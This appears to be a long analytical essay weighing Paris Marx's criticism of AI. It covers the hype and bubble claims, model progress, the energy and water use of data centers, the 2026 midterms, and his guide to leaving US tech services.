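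Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he complained that Newton had ignored the heads of Microsoft and Google, who had recently reached similar conclusions about the limits of language models. Another critic, Benjamin Riley, replaced Newton's two camps with at least nine groups of skeptics. One group studies both what the tools can do and where they fail, and the programmer Willison (2024) was happy to find himself in it.

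### Whom AI serves

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object from the left to criticism of AI that centers on hype. Calling a product hype is a technical claim that it can't do what the seller promises, and they think this overlooks what the buyer wants it for. They discuss "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department program that uses AI to find and cancel the visas of people whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy. The software will flag some of the wrong people. But if officials want more deportations and quieter immigrants, these errors help them because anyone could be flagged next.

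They similarly argue that an employer can hold down pay by threatening to replace people, and that the replacement only has to be cheap and passable, like IKEA furniture. The advertising is meant for investors, and workers are "the target of the threat".

Marx already agreed with much of this. In July 2023, he had written in Disconnect that AI was "one of the weapons" employers would use against workers. His reply to Newton also quotes Ali Alkhatib, and Blix and Glimmer rely on Alkhatib's essay *Defining AI*. Alkhatib calls AI "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and toward centralized power. In Alkhatib's view, technical details don't affect whether something belongs to that project.

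The objection applies better to Marx's policy advice. His case against Sanders's plans makes the right policy depend on how well the technology works, although under Alkhatib's definition it shouldn't. Marx also told Newton that AI can be real or fake depending on the implementation, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that ignores implementations. Under that definition, the tuberculosis detector must either serve to centralize power or not count as AI, and a clinic using it might reasonably think neither was true.

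Blix and Glimmer also underrate the technical question of what AI can do. A threat to replace workers weakens if the replacement never arrives, as it never did for most drivers and baristas in the 2010s. *What's the right way to talk about AI?* (mathbabe, 2025) sided with Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, who thought critics were too dismissive and asked why it matters whether AI thinks like a person if it is better than you at your job. Whether AI really is better matters a great deal to the person who has the job.

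### Have the systems kept improving?

Marx told Newton there was "little reason" to think generative AI would "exponentially improve indefinitely". Few people would disagree with such a cautious claim, and Newton had not seen exponential progress in o1 either. A month later, Marx made a claim that is easier to check, writing in Disconnect that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been "struggling to make their models better even with greater scale". He was discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model rivaled American ones at an estimated training cost of $5.6 million.

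If they were struggling, the struggle did not last. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which was three months before Marx's reply to Newton. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend.

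AI has also solved math problems that had been open for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later had the proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November, also with AI. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of spaces, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

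These results are strong evidence against Marx's doubts about improvement. They also weaken his claim that AI can only reassemble what people have already made, since nobody had written these proofs before. However, he made that claim about art, and what is true of mathematical proofs may not be true of art.

Marcus can still defend part of his position, because he had told Newton that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from companies adding something besides more data and computing power. Karpf noticed at the time that OpenAI was already promoting o1 as a way around the limits of scale. Marx may have been right to doubt that bigger models would be enough, but the companies found other ways to improve them.

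### Do the companies oversell them?

Marx's other charge against the industry, that it exaggerates what AI can do for "ideological and commercial reasons", has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

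The same test is also awkward for Marx, who wrote in Disconnect in July 2024 that generative AI had "few real beneficial use cases". Two Claude models have since matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, work that Epoch would otherwise pay someone to do.

Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Anyone selling AI on the 180% figure is overselling it, but a 30% rise in releases is still a lot for a workplace tool and more than "hot air".

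*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and their colleagues did not reverse a larger share of them. The study therefore supports Newton's view of what the tools can do, while Marx had said that employers would use them to make demands like this one.

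### The AI bubble

People who speak of an AI bubble think investment in AI exceeds what its revenue can justify and will collapse. Marx has used the word since July 2023, when he wrote in Disconnect that founders and investors were hoping to "cash in on the latest AI bubble". He took his theory of bubbles from the historian Malcolm Harris, who argues that Silicon Valley learned from the dot-com crash to keep creating bubbles, profit from each until it collapsed, and start again. Marx also compared ChatGPT's rise to those of earlier products that most people had forgotten a few years later.

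His later essays were no more precise. In early 2024 he introduced a piece on Altman by saying the hype around ChatGPT was beginning to wane. In July 2024 he noted in Disconnect that the rise of the chipmaker Nvidia had prompted questions about a bubble, but he did not answer them. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he wrote in Disconnect that American plans for AI infrastructure, including a project worth up to $500 billion, "might all be up in the air". None of these essays gives a date for a crash. Where he suggested that interest or investment was about to fall, he was wrong, as both kept growing.

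Other critics have taken firmer positions. In *Two ways it might all fall apart*, published in August, Marcus (2026) still expected "the whole thing" to collapse "sooner or later". New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* describes a share bubble that rests on a credit bubble, which is more dangerous because defaults can spread through the whole financial system.

Share prices did fall in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). That is a serious fall, but these shares had also risen sharply. In *The Chips Are Down*, Krugman described a day when the same index lost 8% and was still up 157% over the past year.

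The companies' accounts are more useful for judging whether there is a bubble. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Newton had defined "real" as likely to sustain a large and profitable industry, and the industry is large, but its best-known company is still losing money.

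American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) separates two questions that Marx tends to treat as one: whether language models have value, and whether they have enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. A crash would settle only the second question, since people kept using the internet after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

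## Data centers and dependence on US tech companies

Much of the spending that has raised fears of an AI bubble is going into data centers. In January 2024, Sam Altman told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we still don't appreciate the energy needs of this technology". He said AI would need an energy breakthrough, and that until it came the world might have to use "geoengineering as a stopgap", meaning deliberate interference with the climate to limit warming. Marx took up data centers the next month in the Disconnect essay "AI is fueling a data center boom. It must be stopped." Most of what he has since written about AI's physical impact builds on that essay.

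### Why cloud companies want more computing

Amazon Web Services began renting out computing power in 2006, and many companies stopped buying their own servers. Microsoft and Google entered the same business. Marx argues that this gave all three a reason to make everything people do on computers require more computing power, because their cloud businesses grow only if customers need more of it. In his view, they therefore push AI tools on businesses that have no use for them, and they benefit when products collect more data or include features nobody asked for. He adds that many people in the industry equate more computing with progress, so they don't ask what it is for.

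Cloud companies do have an incentive to sell more computing, but their customers pay for what they rent and so have a reason to use less. Marx's example of waste also doesn't fit well with the theory that this incentive drives the use of AI. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, had told Reuters that an answer from Google's chatbot would probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google would bear that cost itself, so fear of losing users to ChatGPT explains its decision to offer chatbot answers better than a wish to sell computing does.

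The cloud business runs on hyperscale data centers, which usually cover more than 10,000 square feet and hold over 5,000 servers. Many are far larger. Microsoft's campus in Quincy, Washington, has 20 data centers and almost half a million servers. At the end of 2020, the world had 597 hyperscale centers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled half of them. By mid-2023 there were 926, and Synergy Research expected another 427 in the following years.

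### What happened to the electricity forecasts

Marx took his main forecast from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The agency estimated that data centers, AI and crypto together used 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2022 and could use up to 1,050 TWh in 2026, about as much as Japan uses.

Demand has grown more slowly than that. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones explicitly included crypto and the newer ones are for data centers, but crypto can't plausibly make up the difference. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data center use grew by 17% that year. If it grows at the same rate in 2026, it will reach about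 570 TWh. Crypto would then have to use some 480 TWh to reach the old figure, more than data centers, AI and crypto together used in 2022. Marx did write "up to", and 1,050 TWh was the top of the agency's range. The doubling he warned about still looks likely, but several years later than he suggested.

His forecast for Ireland also looks too high. The IEA thought data centers, AI and crypto could use a third of the country's electricity in 2026, up from 17% in 2022. In *What's the problem with AI?*, an interview with Marx, his Irish interviewers counted 82 data centers using about 20% of the country's "energy", presumably meaning electricity. That is a very large share for one industry, but well below a third.

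### Local resistance and the "NIMBY" charge

The cases that matter most to Marx are local ones that national totals don't show. In Kansas, the life of a coal plant was extended by five years to supply a Meta data center and a battery factory. *The Oregonian* spent 13 months trying to find out how much water Google used in The Dalles, Oregon. Google's use had tripled in five years and made up 29% of the city's supply in 2021. Microsoft had said a data center in North Holland would need 12 to 20 million liters of water a year, but residents discovered that it was using 84 million, during a drought.

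People in Santiago, Chile, fought a Google data center because they feared having to rely on water trucks. People in Spain, France and Uruguay also campaigned against data centers, and Singapore and the Netherlands had imposed moratoriums over energy use. Defenders of the industry called this "data center NIMBYism", after "not in my backyard", meaning that people accept a development only if it is built somewhere else. Marx answered that the residents had real concerns about how the buildings would affect their communities.

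That doesn't fully answer the charge, because a resident can be right about the local water supply and still only push the data center into the next county. Marx's better answer is that the public should decide which technologies it needs, and therefore how much computing to build. He is "quite certain" that people would choose far less than the tech companies want. He may be right, but ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users suggest otherwise. Someone might want the chatbot but object to the data center that runs it, and a public debate would have to settle that conflict.

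### Emissions

"Generative AI is a climate disaster" followed in July 2024. Google had just reported a 48% rise in its emissions over five years, and Microsoft's emissions had risen about 30% since 2020. Google had promised to reach net zero by 2030, and Microsoft had promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by the same year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had set its "moonshot" before the AI boom and that the moon was now five times as far away. Marx concluded that Smith would not let the climate get in the way of selling AI. Microsoft already had more than 5 gigawatts of server capacity and had reportedly spent over $50 billion on new data centers in a year.

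The International Bar Association's *Sustainability* gives the same percentages and quotes Google, which attributed the rise to higher data center energy use and emissions from its suppliers. Generative AI can't account for all of the rise, because Google's five-year period began in 2019, well before ChatGPT. Marx blames one product in his headline for the growth of a whole industry, though the companies' own plans gave him good reason to expect AI to drive later growth.

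### The case for the defense

The national and local effects of data centers differ most for water. Marx reports that Google's data centers used 5.2 billion gallons in 2022, up 20% in a year. At 80 gallons per person per day, a typical American figure for home use, that would supply a city of about 180,000 people. This is modest for a company with billions of users, even allowing for the extra water that power stations need. But it doesn't lessen the burden on The Dalles, which suggests that the debate about water should focus on where companies build.

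Marx is also inconsistent about what caused the growth in water use. In February 2024 he quoted the researcher Shaolei Ren, who attributed most of the growth to AI. By July he was saying the same 2022 figures came from before generative AI took off, and that later figures were probably worse.

A single chatbot question uses very little energy. Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which Willison (2025) calculated is equal to five to ten seconds of Netflix streaming. Altman has an obvious interest in reporting a low number, and an average query is a poor guide to the energy used by video generation or a long AI agent task. Even so, ten billion such queries a day would use only about 1.2 TWh a year, a quarter of 1% of what data centers used in 2025.

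The energy trade site Enlit reports the IEA's finding that power use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity demand from AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. Total demand can rise while each task uses less power if companies sell far more tasks. The efficiency gains count against Marx's claim that cloud companies profit by making each task use more computing, but the growth in demand supports his larger point that they will keep looking for ways to sell more computing.

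The most ambitious defense is that AI will cut more emissions than it causes. Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, co-wrote an article claiming that AI could prevent 5% to 10% of emissions by 2030, as much as the European Union emits. That would far exceed the emissions from data centers, which will use only about 3% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only one source of emissions. But Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026) traces the claim to a paper by Google and Boston Consulting Group that the energy analyst Ketan Joshi found to be little more than a blog post. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) judges the evidence for such benefits to be weak in general. He also separates generative AI from older kinds, because uses such as wind forecasting don't need the data centers that chatbots do.

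Seven environmental groups paid for Joshi's report, so its funders also have an interest in the issue. Marx himself relied on Boston Consulting Group for a forecast that American data centers would triple their electricity use between 2022 and 2030, to 7.5% of the national total. He is less convincing when he calls Bill Gates's view "climate denial". Gates had told governments to "not go overboard" about AI's energy use because AI would cut total emissions. That prediction is optimistic and has little support, but Gates was not denying that the climate is warming.

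Local tax revenue is the argument for data centers that should matter most to host communities, and the industry has been vague about it. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned after the 2026 midterms that places with moratoriums could lose tax revenue and payments from tech companies, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report gives no amounts from him. Any estimate of the revenue would have to subtract the tax breaks that attracted the companies, such as Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centers, which the state's governor-elect wants to abolish.

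### *Hyperscale* and the midterms

*Hyperscale* came out in October 2026, from Riverhead in the United States and Profile in Britain. In *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, Marx (2026) described it as the first book from a major publisher to cover both the data center boom and the backlash. Its thesis, according to the book's website, is that the greatest threat is "not the specter of AI overlords" but an environmental disaster that has already begun. Marx made his older argument about extinction in the same terms. Tech companies, according to the website, are taking energy and water from vulnerable communities to meet "dubious market demand".

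Reviewers liked the book. The *Financial Times* longlisted it for its business book award and called it a "polemical on-the-ground investigation". Kirkus praised it as vigorously researched "advocacy journalism", and even the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, found it well argued. Marx collects these quotes on the book's own site, so they are the most favorable ones available. The words "polemical" and "advocacy" still indicate that the book argues for a position.

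Two weeks after publication, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Marx wrote the next day that the tech industry was potentially an even bigger loser than Donald Trump. He pointed to an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after accusing his opponent of giving the state's tax money to Meta. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on data centers, became the first Democrat to win the governorship since 1990. Voters in ten states also decided ballot measures on data centers, and Marx thought the results gave their governments an "overwhelming mandate" to crack down.

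Election reporting supports much of this. In *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting bigger*, Herrera (2026) also expected the results to cause upheaval in data center strongholds such as Texas. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, noted that several communities had voted for restrictions. ABC News reported that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 wanted tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

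The same report, however, says data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. This is consistent with the exit poll, since a voter can call several things a major factor but care most about something other than data centers. Candidates often made data centers part of a broader complaint about the cost of living, especially electricity bills, and voters were also angry with Trump that year. It is therefore hard to know how many votes data centers changed on their own.

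Pressure on the industry did not come only from Democrats. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate pushed David Crowley, the Democrat who won, into supporting a moratorium. Across the races, 32 of the 34 winners held roughly the same position, so it was plainly popular, but it explains little about why one candidate beat another. Before the vote, Semafor's *The year tech started losing* described a wider mood, with people looking for candidates who would protect their jobs, homes and time from anyone promising transformation.

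Marx expected the cleverer executives to make concessions and keep building. Amazon had already said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements for data centers. Companies were also adopting closed-loop cooling, which reuses water but, according to Marx, involves a chemical tradeoff they had not disclosed. He was proved right about the concessions the day after he published, when OpenAI announced new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules".

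### Why Marx doesn't want better billionaires

Marx ended his February 2024 essay by writing that Altman "must be stopped, and we can't stop there", and the second clause matters more to his politics. In an essay on Davos for Disconnect, he described Altman's language as a mix of faith that AGI is near, delusion that OpenAI's products are bound to make a better world, and deception in using an imagined threat to shape regulation. He also noted that Altman was chairman of two nuclear energy companies, Helion and Oklo, so an energy breakthrough could make him richer as well as power his chatbots.

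But Marx thinks Silicon Valley's leaders generally share this outlook. Elon Musk wants to electrify everything so that little else has to change and he can keep using a private jet, and Gates has spent years presenting climate change as a problem for technology and markets. In each case, Marx argues, the poor will suffer while the world waits for the technology to be invented.

Marx made the same argument about Altman's wish to give people ten more years of healthy life. Rich Americans already live about 15 years longer than poor ones, and in Disconnect Marx blamed inequality, which an app cannot fix. A blog post on the essay, *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, linked it to what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "technological solutionism", the habit of inventing products for problems that proven public policies could solve. The post suggests universal healthcare would do more for most people's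 lifespans than "biohacking". That seems right for the near future, though a government can fund clinics while a billionaire funds research on aging.

Disconnect's *Better founders won't fix Silicon Valley*, from mid-2025, argues more generally that replacing tech billionaires would not help much, though Marx calls them "terrible people". His example is Google. As doctoral students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that advertising would compromise a search engine and that it was important to have one "in the academic realm". They then founded a company and took it public. Google limited its advertising at first but dropped the limits as shareholders expected more growth. Marx thinks any other executives would have done the same.

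Marx allows for exceptions, naming the nonprofit Wikipedia and the messaging app Signal. A reader's comment below the essay offers a better test of his theory than any he provides. Jimmy Wales co-founded both Wikipedia and Fandom, a commercial host for fan-written encyclopedias, and the commenter thinks Wikipedia has stayed great while Fandom has become "complete garbage". Because the two share a founder, incentives seem to explain the difference. But this is only one pair, and Marx's theory leaves too little room for choice. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation, although both companies need investors and are racing to build the same thing.

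### "Getting off US tech: a guide"

Tech billionaires put hundreds of millions of dollars into Trump's campaign and sat in the front row at his second inauguration in January 2025. According to Disconnect's *Getting off US tech is no easy task*, this alliance and American threats against other countries finally made Marx start replacing the US tech services he used. He published "Getting off US tech: a guide" in July 2025 and has kept revising it, most recently on 20 May 2026.

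The guide is for people without technical skills. Marx recommends starting with a suite of services, and he uses the Swiss company Proton for email, storage and passwords. He also uses the Norwegian browser Vivaldi, the French search engine Qwant and the French music service Deezer. He tells readers to give up Uber and call a taxi. He acknowledges that he still uses some US products. People send him Google Docs, he needs WhatsApp when he travels, and he keeps his Mac and iPhone. "Being a purist isn't possible," he writes in Disconnect. The website for *Hyperscale* links to Amazon, with a note that a local bookstore is better.

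The guide and the data center essays are about the same companies. Many services from outside the United States still run on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so a user who leaves Gmail can still indirectly be a customer of these companies. Marx decided against the Canadian password manager 1Password for this reason. He also stopped recommending the German search engine Ecosia as highly as Qwant after Ecosia drew criticism for pushing generative AI.

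In Disconnect's *We need to reassess our relationship to digital tech*, Marx argues that dependence on US tech companies gives Washington and the companies leverage over other governments. Countries hesitate to regulate American firms because they fear tariffs and lost investment. This plausibly explains why so much talk of digital sovereignty in 2025 led to so little action, though Europe's lack of equally good alternatives would have slowed progress anyway.

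The guide reached readers beyond the newsletter. Marx repeated its case on the 300th episode of his podcast, *We Need to Cut Our Dependence on US Tech*, and someone posted the guide to an online forum for people who want to buy European. The thread, *Getting off US tech*, drew 20 comments, some with more suggestions. Dubroy (2026), in *De-Googling*, found the guide helpful while moving to European services, but was "under no illusion" that losing one customer would matter to the big companies, and mainly wanted to reduce risk and support smaller firms.

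Belshaw, a sympathetic critic who pays for Disconnect, thinks the guide wrongly assumes that people choose technology rationally. In *The uncomfortable truth about getting people off US tech*, Belshaw argues that people use what their friends use, and switch when a crisis makes staying feel dangerous and others are leaving too. Marx's own experience fits this well. He had been considering the move for some time before the inauguration pushed him into it, and he still can't leave WhatsApp because so many other people use it.

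Marx doesn't expect consumer choices to be enough. He wants governments to fund alternatives that put the public before shareholders. His essay on founders raises a problem for his guide, because most of what the guide recommends comes from private companies. If the pressure to grow corrupted Google, it could also corrupt a successful European rival. He already avoids Spotify, a Swedish company, partly because of how it treats artists and partly because its chief executive invested in military drones.
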